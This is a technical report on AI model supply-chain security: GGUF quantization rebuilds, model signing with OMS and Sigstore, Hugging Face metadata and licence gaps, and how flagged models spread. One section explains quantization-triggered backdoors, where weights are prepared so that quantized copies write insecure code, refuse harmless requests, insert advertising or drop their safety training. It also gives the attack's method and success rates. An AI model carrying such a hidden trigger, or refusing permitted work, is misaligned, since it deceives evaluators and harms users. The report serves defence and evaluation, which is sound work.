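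The project has changed since then, and Bevenius (2026) announced its first numbered major version in *llama.cpp v1.0.0* on 13 November. Anyone who makes or rebuilds a file with a recent release should check and record the compiler setting. A change to the default would not alter files already on the hub.

theadamdanielsson also develops ggufpacker, which puts much of the proposed system into practice. It packages the inputs of a quantization as a recipe, rebuilds the file on different machines using public CI, and publishes attestations that the results match exactly.

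ggufpacker works best for files made with the contraction fix. For older files, it can rebuild Q8_0 versions exactly, but most files in the newer block formats, including Q4_K_M, need an extra set of corrections to restore the published bytes. ggufpacker cannot attest those files, because the corrections could contain tampering as easily as rounding differences.

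## Weights prepared to turn harmful when quantized

An exact rebuild links a quantized file to its source weights, but it gives no protection if someone has prepared those weights so that the full-precision model behaves well and an honestly made quantized copy does not. Researchers call this a quantization-conditioned attack or backdoor. Quantization itself is the trigger, so the user doesn't have to type anything unusual, such as the particular phrase that might set off an ordinary backdoor.

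### How two versions of a model can differ

Quantization gives many different weights the same stored code. In the earlier Q4_0 example, with a scale of 0.05, every weight between 0.075 and 0.125 gets the code 2, and the runtime restores them all as 0.10. Someone could change a weight from 0.12 to 0.08 without changing the quantized file, as long as the scale stayed the same. The full-precision model would change, because it uses the weight itself.

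One such change has little effect, but a model has billions of weights. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that two full-precision models can have the same quantized version and still produce different outputs. Many full-precision models therefore share any given harmful quantized version, and an attacker needs to find only one that behaves well.

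Researchers first demonstrated such attacks on image classifiers. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) extended them to language models of one to seven billion parameters. The paper used the 8-bit format LLM.int8() and the 4-bit formats NF4 and FP4, three simple formats that people often apply themselves after downloading a full-precision model. At full precision, the prepared version of StarCoder 3B, a programming model, wrote code with no detected vulnerability in 82.6 per cent of tests, compared with 2.8 per cent after 8-bit quantization. The original model scored 70.5 per cent at full precision, so anyone comparing the two before quantization would have thought the prepared one safer.

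### The attack on GGUF files

*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that the k-quant formats, which include Q4_K_M, can be attacked using an estimate of how far each weight can move before the quantized file changes. These formats had looked harder to attack because their scales come from a search over many weights together, so the exact limit for one weight can't be calculated.

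In this scenario, the attacker publishes a fine-tuned model at full precision. The attacker knows how llama.cpp quantizes but cannot alter the program. An honest third party then converts the model to GGUF and uploads the result for other people to download, as community uploaders routinely do.

The researchers tested three harmful behaviours in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, using nine formats from Q2_K to Q6_K. The quantized model was meant to write insecure code, refuse harmless requests with a plausible excuse, or mention McDonald's in its answers. The researchers used a GitHub code scanner to look for vulnerabilities and another language model to judge the refusals. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B in per cent. For the last column, they prepared one model per behaviour to show that behaviour in all nine formats.

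| Measure | Original model | Prepared for Q4_K_M, full precision | Prepared for Q4_K_M, quantized | Prepared for nine formats, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with no detected vulnerability | 71.5 | 99.9 | 20.0 | 11.3–44.4 |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7 | 1.4 | 24.2 | 21.1–31.7 |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1 | 0.6 | 86.9 | 23.9–85.9 |

The paper's headline figures of 88.7, 30.1 and 85.0 percentage points are the largest gaps between full precision and a quantized copy, for models that were each prepared for all nine formats. The refusal attack is the weakest, since the quantized model still answered at least two thirds of harmless requests in every format. But because one model covers all nine formats, an attacker doesn't need to guess which format people will choose.

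The insecure-code model kept its other abilities. The original scored 37.9 per cent on HumanEval's programming problems, and the prepared model's Q4_K_M copy scored 36.5 per cent. A test like Patodiya's, which looks for near-total failure, would probably not flag that copy.

In a further experiment, Egashira and colleagues targeted the safety training of four smaller chat models and measured how often each complied with harmful requests. The original Qwen2.5 3B complied with 6.0 per cent of them, the prepared full-precision model with 8.0 per cent, and its Q4_K_M copy with 93.7 per cent. For Llama 3.2 3B, the corresponding rates were 10.3, 0.0 and 75.0 per cent.

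The method worked only partly on other kinds of quantization. With GPTQ, which uses calibration data, it still produced insecure code but added McDonald's to only 1.1 per cent of answers. *Widening the Gap* (Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a different attack that works on GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF's I-quants, a family of low-bit formats that includes IQ4_XS. Switching to a more sophisticated format therefore no longer reliably avoids the problem.

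### A failed attempt and a successful one

Liu and Tsai ran the public *Mind the Gap* code on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and did not get a working attack. This is weak evidence that the attack is difficult, because they describe the attempt as preliminary, trained for only a few hundred steps, and used a smaller model than any in the main *Mind the Gap* experiments. Still, the result suggests that running the published code may not be enough to make the attack work, and that the success rates in the table may not apply to every model.

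Seo, Park and Park (2026) had more success with the 2024 attack. In *ReQOR*, they used it on four models of roughly 1.5 to 3 billion parameters to compare defences. None of the prepared models complied with harmful requests at full precision. After quantization they complied with 82 to 89 per cent, averaged over LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4. The McDonald's version was less effective, at 16 to 38 per cent. These results confirm that the general approach works outside the original laboratory, but they do not replicate the attack on GGUF k-quants.

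### Why signatures and rebuilds pass the file

Suppose an attacker publishes a prepared model under their own account and signs the weights. An honest uploader downloads them, checks the signature, makes a Q4_K_M file and signs that too, with a complete list of inputs. An independent rebuilder follows the list and gets the same bytes.

Every check gives a correct result. The signatures identify the publishers and show that nobody changed the files after signing. The rebuild shows that the quantized file came from the stated weights. In the insecure-code case, the file also works about as well as any other 4-bit copy. Of the five properties, the quantized file lacks only benign behaviour, which none of these checks measures.

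Rebuilding can expose a cheating quantizer, but Liu and Tsai state that it does not protect a verifier against a maliciously prepared source. Special hardware that attests to the quantization would not help either, because the conversion itself would be honest.

Provenance still has some practical use. If someone discovers that a model is harmful when quantized, a hub could use records of source weights to find the other files made from it. Users could also check whose weights a file was made from. The attacker has to control the source, so a file made from a well-known developer's own checkpoint carries less risk than one made from a stranger's fine-tune.

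Further training does not necessarily remove the hidden behaviour. *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* (Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version designed to survive further training, so the person who publishes a fine-tuned model and the person who quantizes it may both be unaware of the behaviour. Checking the base model may not be enough either, because the attack in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) comes in an add-on adapter and leaves the base model untouched.

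### What a full-precision evaluation can certify

Safety tests on a full-precision checkpoint do not test its quantized copies. People often extend the results to those copies, which is reasonable for untampered weights because ordinary quantization usually changes a model only a little. The attack, however, prepares weights so that quantization makes the model harmful. The prepared Llama 3.2 3B complied with no harmful requests at full precision, so an evaluator could have rated it safer than the original.

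Dardini and colleagues found the same gap in translation models. They prepared two models to confuse friend and enemy when translating military messages from English into Ukrainian. They measured no such errors at 16 bits, but after quantization up to 85 per cent of translations swapped friend and enemy. The messages were synthetic, which may have made the corruption easier for the models to learn.

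How well the attack transferred between formats depended on the format and the model, and bit width alone did not predict it. A clean result for one quantized file therefore doesn't show that another file of the same model is safe, even at the same bit width. Dardini and colleagues conclude that certification has to include the final configuration people will run.

A safety report for a GGUF release should identify the exact file the evaluators tested, preferably by its hash. It may be reasonable for a developer who publishes 15 formats to run the full set of tests on the most popular file and a shorter set on the other 14, as long as the report lists which tests each file got.

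### Testing the quantized file

In 2024, Egashira and colleagues advised users to evaluate the quantized model before relying on it and urged hubs to check whether uploaded models turn malicious when quantized. They wrote that such thorough evaluation was then "entirely absent" from popular model-sharing platforms.

Such testing examines the file itself, whatever the attacker did to the source, but the tester has to look for the right behaviour. A scan for insecure code would miss a model that advertises hamburgers. *AGENTQ* (2026) extends the attack to agents, which use tools to carry out tasks and so can cause a wider range of harms.

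A tester who has both versions could give them the same prompts and examine the answers that differ. The tester wouldn't need to guess the attacker's aim, but would need to know how much ordinary quantization changes a model's answers. Seo and colleagues found that quantization disturbed the internal calculations of prepared models more than those of clean ones. They measured this by comparing each prepared model with a clean copy, which a defender generally lacks.

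### Noise, altered rounding and repair

Other defences try to disable the attack without detecting it. The simplest adds a little random noise to the weights before quantization, which pushes some weights across a rounding boundary. In the 2024 experiments on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of secure code after 8-bit quantization from 18.5 to 97.5 per cent, but ten times as much noise ruined the model's ability to program.

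Egashira and colleagues found that noise also worked against the GGUF attack, but the right amount depended on the model. A noise level of 0.0001 was enough for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.001 noticeably reduced its quality, but 0.001 was best for Qwen2.5 3B. They found these values by trying several levels against a known attack, which a defender who does not know whether a model is malicious cannot do.

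A more selective defence changes how some weights are rounded. Attackers rely on standard quantization rounding each weight to the nearest available value. *Nearest is Not Dearest* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) protected image classifiers by rounding selected weights the other way. *Breaking the Rounding Trap* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models with QuantGuard, which uses a small set of harmless examples to learn which roundings to change while keeping the model's outputs close to those at full precision. In tests on six models with INT8, FP4 and NF4, QuantGuard reduced the attacks' success to about the level of a clean model.

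Seo and colleagues confirmed in November 2026 that QuantGuard stops most of the older attacks, although 63 per cent of harmful requests still succeeded in one case on Google's Gemma 2 2B. QuantGuard failed against the newer attack from *Widening the Gap*. Their own defence, ReQOR, did much better. It compares the calculations of the full-precision and quantized models on 50 harmless prompts, then adds a correction that restores the most important differences. The table shows the newer attack's average success in eight tests.

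| Defence | What it changes | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 68.2% |
| Random noise (0.001) | All weights, slightly | 58.7% |
| QuantGuard | The direction of some roundings | 69.4% |
| ReQOR, small correction | Adds a correction to the quantized model | 6.9% |
| ReQOR, full correction | Adds a larger correction | 0.3% |

Seo and colleagues suggest that QuantGuard failed because it only chooses between neighbouring values, while the newer attack distorts the set of values itself. ReQOR does better but uses more memory. In a separate test, its full correction increased the average size of the quantized models from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB, losing much of the memory saved by quantization, while its small correction increased it to 2.90 GiB. They have not tested ReQOR against an attacker who designs the weights to evade it.

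People who download GGUF files cannot yet rely on any of these defences. The QuantGuard experiments and the main ReQOR experiments use formats other than k-quants. Noise has worked on k-quants, but only after it was tuned for each model.

### Altered rounding conflicts with exact rebuilding

Liu and Tsai point out that defences such as QuantGuard depart from the standard transformation, so a rebuild with ordinary llama.cpp would not match a protected file. Rounding a weight the other way moves its code by one step, the same change they used to simulate tampering. A verifier who saw only the mismatch could wrongly conclude that a publisher who had applied such a defence had tampered with the file.

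The publisher could avoid this by including the defence in the recipe, with its software version, settings and examples. But QuantGuard learns its roundings through repeated optimization, which other people's computers may not reproduce exactly. Liu and Tsai could not reproduce even an importance matrix, which involves no training. Publishing the adjusted full-precision weights would be safer, because others could repeat the quantization from them. But they would need another way to check that the adjustment was harmless, because the adjusted weights would not match the developer's signature. Adding noise creates the same difficulty unless the publisher discloses how to regenerate it.

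ReQOR fits better with rebuilding because it does not change the quantized weights and stores its correction separately. A rebuilder could check the main file in the usual way, then examine the correction as an additional input. The user would have to load both, because the main file alone would still contain the attack.

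## Signed models: what the OpenSSF standard and Nvidia's catalogue certify

The signature files that IBM publishes with its Granite 4 checkpoints use the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) standard. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, developed it with Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. Someone who downloads a signed model can check who published it and whether anyone has changed it since. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first stable version of the software on 4 April 2025 in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. They noted that hubs did not indicate whether an uploaded model was the one its developer had meant to release.

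### How signing works

A release may contain weights, a tokenizer, a chat template and settings in separate files. OMS covers them all with one signature:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file. It can split a very large file into chunks, hash them in parallel, and then hash the list of results.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret key.
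4. If the publisher uses Sigstore, an open-source signing service, the software also records the signature in a public log.
5. It saves the signed manifest in a separate file, usually `model.sig`, which the publisher uploads with the model.
6. After downloading, the user's software checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) sets out the signature format. Signing does not change the model files, so it works for GGUF and any other format. An OMS manifest lists only the finished files, whereas the manifest that Liu and Tsai propose for quantizers would also list the inputs used to make them.

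### A release of four files

Suppose a developer signs and uploads a model that accepts images. An intruder then edits the chat template on the hub. A user downloads the release and runs the check, with these results (the hashes are invented and shortened):

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| `model-Q4_K_M.gguf` | 8f2c… | 8f2c… | Yes |
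| `image-encoder.gguf` | 41d7… | 41d7… | Yes |
| `chat_template.jinja` | c09a… | 5be3… | No |
| `README.md` | 77e1… | 77e1… | Yes |

One mismatch is enough for the software to reject the release, even though the weights are intact.

The intruder could write the new hash into the manifest, but then the developer's signature would no longer match it. The intruder could also sign the new manifest under another identity. That signature would be valid, so the user has to tell the software whose signature to expect. Users following IBM's instructions, for example, enter the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com.

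Two other attacks are harder to stop. The intruder could delete the signature, and only a user who requires one would reject the files. The intruder could also restore an older release that the developer signed, perhaps one with a known fault. Kliukovkin (2026) points out in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that the old signature still passes unless the user also checks which version it belongs to.

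Signing models is useful because access to a hub account is too easy to steal. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 discovery of 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens. A thief with a token that allows uploads could replace a publisher's files but could not sign them as the publisher.

### Signing without a long-term key

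Publishers have traditionally kept one secret key for years. They must protect it and replace it if it leaks, which Google (2025) says the average developer would not want to do. Sigstore offers "keyless" signing, which still uses a key, but only for a few minutes:

1. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or Microsoft one, and receives a token that confirms the identity.
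2. The signing software creates a new pair of keys, one secret and one public.
3. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the identity. The certificate typically lasts ten minutes.
4. The software signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Sigstore's log, which returns a proof that it has recorded them.
5. The publisher no longer needs the secret key.

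According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, users can verify the model after the certificate expires, because the publisher uploads the certificate and the log's proof with the model.

Sigstore's append-only log follows the idea behind Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which website owners can look for certificates they never requested. That system grew out of a 2011 attack on DigiNotar, a company that issued website certificates. If an employee secretly signed a bad model in a company's name, the signature would be valid, but the company could find it in Sigstore's log. The log also helps expose an attacker who gives one user a different version from everyone else's.

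A log cannot prevent misuse, and it reveals misuse only if someone checks it. According to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, a later version of the OMS software, publishers should monitor the log for entries under their own identity. Sigstore was still developing a tool to automate this.

### Nvidia, Kaggle and Hugging Face

According to Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, a month before the stable version of the signing software came out. The catalogue shows a "Signed" badge on the model's page, and its command-line tool shows which versions are signed.

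Nvidia signs with a long-term key and publishes the matching certificate. To verify a model, the user downloads the model, its signature and the certificate, then runs the OMS software. Verification does not involve a public log. All three files come from Nvidia, so an intruder who controlled the whole service could replace them together, although a user who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate would notice the change.

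One of Nvidia's examples of the badge is on the page for Meta's Llama 3.1. The certificate belongs to Nvidia, so a valid signature shows that Nvidia released this copy, but not that the weights match Meta's release. Confirming that would require a signature or published hash from Meta.

Google, which owns the hub Kaggle, planned to make signing part of the normal upload process, but there is no clear sign that Kaggle went on to sign ordinary uploads. Under the plan, Kaggle would confirm the uploader's identity, obtain a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, sign the model in the uploader's name and display the result. The introduction to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (July 2025) lists Kaggle among the hubs that had integrated OMS, but the rest is about a prototype and an experiment. HiddenLayer also described Google as "prototyping" the system. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* includes NGC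 in a partial list of adopters but does not name Kaggle.

Kaggle's design would save uploaders work but require more trust in the hub. Since Kaggle would both confirm the uploader's identity and do the signing, an intruder who controlled Kaggle could alter a model and sign it as the uploader. The uploader could detect the forgery from the extra entry in the log.

Publishers on Hugging Face can add an OMS signature as an ordinary file, as IBM has done since October 2025. *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* (Crouse, 2025) reports IBM's claim that its models were the first in the world to be both signed and certified under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. Nvidia had already been signing models for about half a year by then.

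As of late 2026, Hugging Face apparently neither verifies OMS signatures nor displays them on model pages. The evidence for this is thin. IBM's users have to verify signatures themselves, and the page for *modelvet*, a small tool for vetting downloads from the hub, describes model signing there as "essentially unadopted". Hugging Face supports an older system in which publishers sign each upload with a key they manage themselves, but studies from 2023 and 2024 cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues found that fewer than 2 per cent of models used it. Nvidia, which already signs its own catalogue, will own the hub if the purchase Huang announced in September 2026 goes through.

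### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone in control of a particular identity signed these exact bytes. If Ollama had signed its broken Qwen2.5-Coder 3B builds, they would have passed verification, as would a signed model that someone had prepared to turn harmful when quantized.

A signature also cannot reveal a change in the program that loads the file, such as llama.cpp's tokenizer repair in 2024. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a library for Python models that records software versions alongside the file's hash and warns if relevant ones have changed. The library gave the expected result in all 14 test scenarios, including some where only unrelated packages had changed. A version difference gives the user a reason to test the model again, though the model may still work correctly.

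### Signed claims about origin and performance

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include Google, Nvidia and IBM, wants publishers to sign more than a list of hashes. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes three kinds of claim:

| Claim | What the signer states | Example for a GGUF release |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | This model has this hash | An ordinary OMS signature |
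| Provenance | This process made the model from these inputs | A quantizer names the source weights and recipe |
| Property | This model has this property | A developer gives a file's benchmark score |

CoSAI expects organisations to adopt the system in stages. They would start by signing their files, then link each model's signature to those of the models it came from. Eventually they would publish detailed records that a company's software could check against the company's rules, for example to reject a model trained on untrusted data. These records overlap with bills of materials, which list a model's components. OMS reserves space for extra fields, but according to the June 2025 announcement, support for them would come in a later version.

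CoSAI also recommends signing a model when training ends and again at publication, because an insider could change it in between. Nvidia signs just before publication, so its signature would not reveal an earlier change.

IBM could use signed property claims to publish a benchmark score with each GGUF file. CoSAI would also let others add their own signed claims, so an independent tester such as Patodiya could publish results for Ollama's files without Ollama's cooperation.

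A signature makes a claim traceable to someone, but the claim may still be false. CoSAI answers that users can stop trusting a signer who makes false claims, but this depends on someone discovering that the claims are false. An outsider could check claims about a quantized file by rebuilding it or rerunning the benchmark. Claims about how a model was trained are much harder to check.

### Proofs about training data

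Meiklejohn and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, propose a way for developers to answer questions about their training data without publishing it. A copyright holder might ask whether a developer had used a particular article, for example. The method works as follows:

1. The developer divides the training data into entries, such as documents or whole datasets.
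2. For each entry, a secret key determines a position in a Merkle tree, the hierarchy of hashes described earlier. The developer stores a hash of the entry there, mixed with a random number so that nobody can guess the contents.
3. The developer publishes the top hash, which fixes every entry below it.
4. When someone asks about an article, the developer computes where it would be in the tree and proves that the position is correct.
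5. The developer then proves that the article is there or that it is absent, without revealing other entries.

In a test with 100 million entries, building the tree took 96 seconds, and each later proof or check took tens of microseconds. The proofs cover only exact entries, so a proof of absence would not rule out a slightly edited copy of the article.

A larger gap, which Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge, is that a developer could leave an article out of the tree and still train on it. To close the gap, the developer would have to prove that training used exactly the listed data. Some methods require showing all the data to a trusted party, such as a regulator. Others keep the data private but do not yet work at the scale of large models. Meiklejohn and colleagues leave a third possibility, training on special hardware that confirms the list, to future work. Their proposal for signing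 models is much closer to practical use.

### Files outside the signature

A signature protects only the files in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) examined releases in which the signature covered the weights or software packages but left out the templates, scripts and configuration files around them. An attacker could alter those files to change what users saw, and the signed parts would still pass verification. Signing the full set of files blocks the attack, because any later change to a template or setting makes verification fail.

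This protection works only if the user requires the original publisher's signature, because someone who republishes an altered release under a new name can sign all of it.

A standard OMS signature covers the whole release, and IBM's instructions exclude only Git's own files. A GGUF file contains the chat template and tokenizer, so a single hash covers them too. But a signature on the GGUF file alone would not cover the template and settings that IBM adds for Ollama. To cover those, IBM would need to sign the complete Ollama release.

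### Servers that download without checking

Many companies run models on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many computers. In July 2026, Kliukovkin studied KServe, a widely used program for running models on Kubernetes. KServe commonly downloads the model from a hub or online storage each time it starts a new copy of the service. Kubernetes can check the signatures of packaged software before running it, but KServe downloads the model files after this check and does not verify them. If someone has replaced the model in storage, the service starts with the replacement.

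Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe check each download against an expected hash, an OMS signature or both. In strict mode, the service would refuse to start if the check failed or the signature was missing. An attacker could then stop the service by damaging the files, which Kliukovkin considers better than running an altered model. A second mode would only warn, to help companies prepare for strict checks.

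The proposal was still under review at the time of the study. A separate Sigstore tool, which Red Hat distributes, can already verify models on Kubernetes, but administrators have to apply it to each service. Kliukovkin wrote the proposal and parts of KServe, and has published the measurements so that others can repeat them.

### The cost of hashing

Meiklejohn and colleagues measured how long signing takes because they expected critics to object that it is too slow. Nearly all of the time goes into reading and hashing the files. Creating and logging the signature adds less than a second, and checking it adds about 6 milliseconds.

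| Measurement | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Meiklejohn and colleagues: hash and sign Llama 3.1 8B | 30 GB | 1.5 seconds |
| Meiklejohn and colleagues: hash and sign Llama 3.1 70B | 263 GB | 2.8 minutes |
| Meiklejohn and colleagues: hash and sign Llama 3.1 405B | 2,276 GB | 32 minutes |
| Dhekne: verify one file | 1.07 GB | 3.3 seconds |
| Kliukovkin: hash after downloading | 140 GB | 20 minutes extra |
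| Kliukovkin: hash while downloading | 140 GB | No measurable extra time |

Meiklejohn and colleagues used a server with 240 GB of memory. The smaller model fitted in memory, but the two larger ones had to be read from disk, which explains the jump in time. Dhekne's slower figure is probably a better guide for a personal computer. At that speed, the 2.49 GB version of Gemma 3 4B would take about eight seconds.

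For very large models, the delay from checking a file depends more on when it is hashed than on the hash calculation itself. Hashing Kliukovkin's 140 GB file after the download added 53 per cent to the delivery time, because the computer had to read the whole file again, while hashing it as it arrived added less than 0.1 per cent.

Some companies may want to check a model every time they load it, in case someone has changed it on their own disk. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves the hashing this requires to the GPU, where it runs up to 269 times faster than on a CPU.

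### Large and small publishers

One objection to signing is that it favours large publishers. A company's IT department may approve only models signed by Nvidia or IBM, even if a volunteer's file is better. CoSAI lists a larger market share among the benefits for publishers who invest in security, which gives some support to this worry. Large companies also have staff to manage keys and watch logs.

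Keyless signing removes most of the work for volunteers, who need only an ordinary online account, one installation command and one signing command, and have no long-term key to protect. If hubs signed uploads automatically, as Kaggle planned, volunteers would not have to do even that. The experience of PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, suggests that this convenience matters. PyPI dropped its older signatures after few developers used them and users could not verify many of the existing ones. In November 2024 it adopted signed statements based on Sigstore.

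The reply is convincing about cost but less so about recognition, because a signature from an unfamiliar address gives a new user little reason to trust a file. Signatures would still help users of someone like bartowski confirm that a new file came from the same person as earlier ones they liked. Volunteers may also hesitate because the log permanently displays the identity they sign with, though they could create a separate account for signing.

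The rules that companies and hubs adopt will mainly determine how much small publishers lose. Accepting only a short list of famous signers would exclude nearly all community uploads. Volunteers could compete on the quality of their work if the rules instead required a signature from any consistent identity and a test of the file.

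## What 1.9 million Hugging Face model records declare

A signature can identify a publisher, but most of what a downloader can learn about a model's origin is text that someone typed on the model card. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues collected the records of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face on 8 August 2025 for *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). Only 29.6 per cent of the records named a base model, the model the publisher started from, and 7.1 per cent named any training dataset.

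The hub has since grown to about 3.3 million models, so the percentages may have changed. Some records list no base model because the model was trained from scratch. But every model was trained on some data, so most of the 92.9 per cent of records without a dataset are missing information, even if the uploader of a quantized copy never knew what the data was.

### Who writes the record

The model card is a text file, and its header holds the entries that the hub reads automatically. An invented header for a quantized file might look like this:

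```
license: apache-2.0
base_model: Qwen/Qwen3-8B
datasets:
  - example-lab/code-problems
pipeline_tag: text-generation
```

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) explains that uploaders supply this information by hand. Besides the licence and the parent, they can state the model's task, the training library and the reuse method (how they made the model from its parent, such as by fine-tuning or quantization). Ajibode and colleagues studied 317,133 language models and found more than half of the licence and reuse-method entries empty.

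The hub checks little of this metadata. Its policy requires a licence, but according to Jewitt and colleagues it does not enforce the policy, and it displays whatever licence label the header contains. They also found 12,514 different dataset names in the records they examined and could match only 10,193 to a dataset on the hub. Many names omitted the organisation, so the hub evidently accepts entries that do not match any of its datasets.

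The hub also uses the `base_model` entry to build the family tree on a model's page. It places the model under the parent given in its card, and lists below it the fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized copies whose cards give it as a base model. The hub does not compare the weights or require the parent's developer to approve the link, so the tree shows only what uploaders have declared.

### When the parent is wrong or missing

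Someone could fine-tune Qwen3 8B so that it turns harmful when quantized, convert the result to GGUF and enter `Qwen/Qwen3-8B` as the base model. The hub would then show the file among the quantized copies of Qwen's own model. A user who prefers files made from a well-known developer's checkpoint would choose it for that reason.

An honest uploader can cause a similar problem by naming the original model instead of the fine-tune they quantized. Even a correct entry gives only a repository name, without a revision, so readers cannot tell from it which version of the parent's weights went into the file.

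A file with no declared parent does not appear in the family tree, so people tracing a fault from a base model to its descendants will miss that file. Users may also see an Apache 2.0 label, which allows commercial use, on a model whose undeclared parent has a license that forbids it.

### How licence terms get lost

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people reuse and sell a work, but whoever passes it on must include the licence text and keep the copyright notices. Jewitt and colleagues looked for the licence texts and notices in supply chains that run from a dataset to a model to a GitHub application. They traced these chains by following the declared datasets and base models and searching GitHub for Python code that loads each model. After they discarded models without a "like" and applications without a star, 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications remained.

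Of the models, 93.4 per cent had no licence file, compared with 96.5 per cent of datasets and 39.8 per cent of applications. The publishers may have put the text elsewhere, so Jewitt and colleagues also ran a licence scanner on the model cards and other likely files. They did this for chains in which all three parts had a permissive label:

| Part of the chain | Number | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
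|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

The gap probably has more to do with the two sites' conventions than with the people using them. GitHub's users expect a licence file in every project, while Hugging Face asks for a licence label in the header. Large organisations do no better than volunteers. Seven of the 462 permissively labelled models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations had both the licence text and a notice, and none of IBM's 13 or Unsloth's 11 did.

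If the first publisher leaves out the notice, later publishers have nothing to copy. `all-MiniLM-L6-v2`, a popular model for comparing sentences, has no full licence text, and 907 applications in the sample depend on it. Notices also disappear when the first publisher does include them. Jewitt and colleagues found 58 links from a fully documented dataset to a model, and the model kept the dataset's notice in 16 of them. They also found 2,104 links from a fully documented model to an application, and the application kept the model's notice in 121, or 5.75 per cent.

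The other 1,983 links do not necessarily break a licence. The search found programs that load a model by name, and these usually download the weights from the hub when they run. Their developers may never have distributed the model and so may owe no notice. Courts have not settled whether a trained model has to carry the notices of its training data, and Jewitt and colleagues leave that question open. The search for notices required the same wording, so it would miss a paraphrase.

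A quantized file contains the model itself in a smaller form, so its uploader is clearly redistributing the developer's work and has to meet the licence's conditions. Missing licence text matters less when developers publish their own models under an MIT label, because their intention is fairly plain, but a careful company would still want the actual terms and the name of whoever granted them.

### Inferring what the uploader left out

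In June 2026 Ajibode and colleagues presented SemFin, a method that fills in missing entries from other information in the repository. Most models on the hub come with `config.json`, the settings file that the Transformers library reads before it loads the weights. SemFin works in three steps:

1. It lists the names of the settings in `config.json`, ignoring their values.
2. It adds the repository's tags, the short labels that describe the model on the hub.
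3. It passes the combined list to classifiers trained on models with complete records. There is one classifier for each of five entries: licence, reuse method, task, model type and training library.

The names are informative because people change the settings when they adapt a model. Derived models often lose general settings for text generation, such as `temperature`, and gain specific ones, such as `problem_type` or quantization details. Across the collection, 68 settings never changed, 2,405 disappeared in some derived models, and 751 were new.

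SemFin identified the model type correctly in 97.7 per cent of cases and the task in 91.3 per cent. The model type is easy to identify, however, because `config.json` normally contains it. A licence is harder to infer in principle, since two developers can release identical networks under different terms. SemFin also produced a prediction for every model, whereas older methods, which copy entries from related models, produced none for 7.5 to 16.6 per cent, but this means it also makes predictions when it has little evidence.

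Ajibode and colleagues used SemFin to fill in missing licences and reuse methods for 167,089 models. The number of family lines with a complete sequence of reuse methods rose from 31,795 to 131,788. The share of licence sequences with an apparent conflict rose only from 34.8 to 36.8 per cent, and the most common conflict was a non-commercial model with a commercially licensed descendant. These results are useful for describing the hub as a whole, but the licences SemFin fills in are statistical guesses, and a company deciding whether it may sell a product needs the real licence of the model it uses.

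SemFin can suggest that a model is a fine-tune, but it does not identify a missing parent, which has to come from another source. Many GGUF repositories would need a different version of the method, because llama.cpp reads its settings from the GGUF file and does not need `config.json`.

### How flagged models spread

The parent models declared in these records are good enough to show that unsafe models spread. In October 2026, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged in its public database by January. Some had hidden changes to the neural network. Others used unsafe file formats such as pickle, a Python format that can run code as soon as a program loads the file.

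| Where the flagged models turned up | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages from those repositories | 68 | 185 packages |
| Later models that declare a flagged parent | 136 | 419 models |
| Spaces, the web applications that Hugging Face hosts | 657 | 1,239 Spaces |

Not every use is dangerous. The model with the most references is one Hugging Face made for automatic tests. The most widely used of the others, a small sentiment classifier named `distilbert-student`, appears in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces and is the declared parent of 24 later models. Only four of those 24 had moved to safetensors, a format that avoids the danger of pickle.

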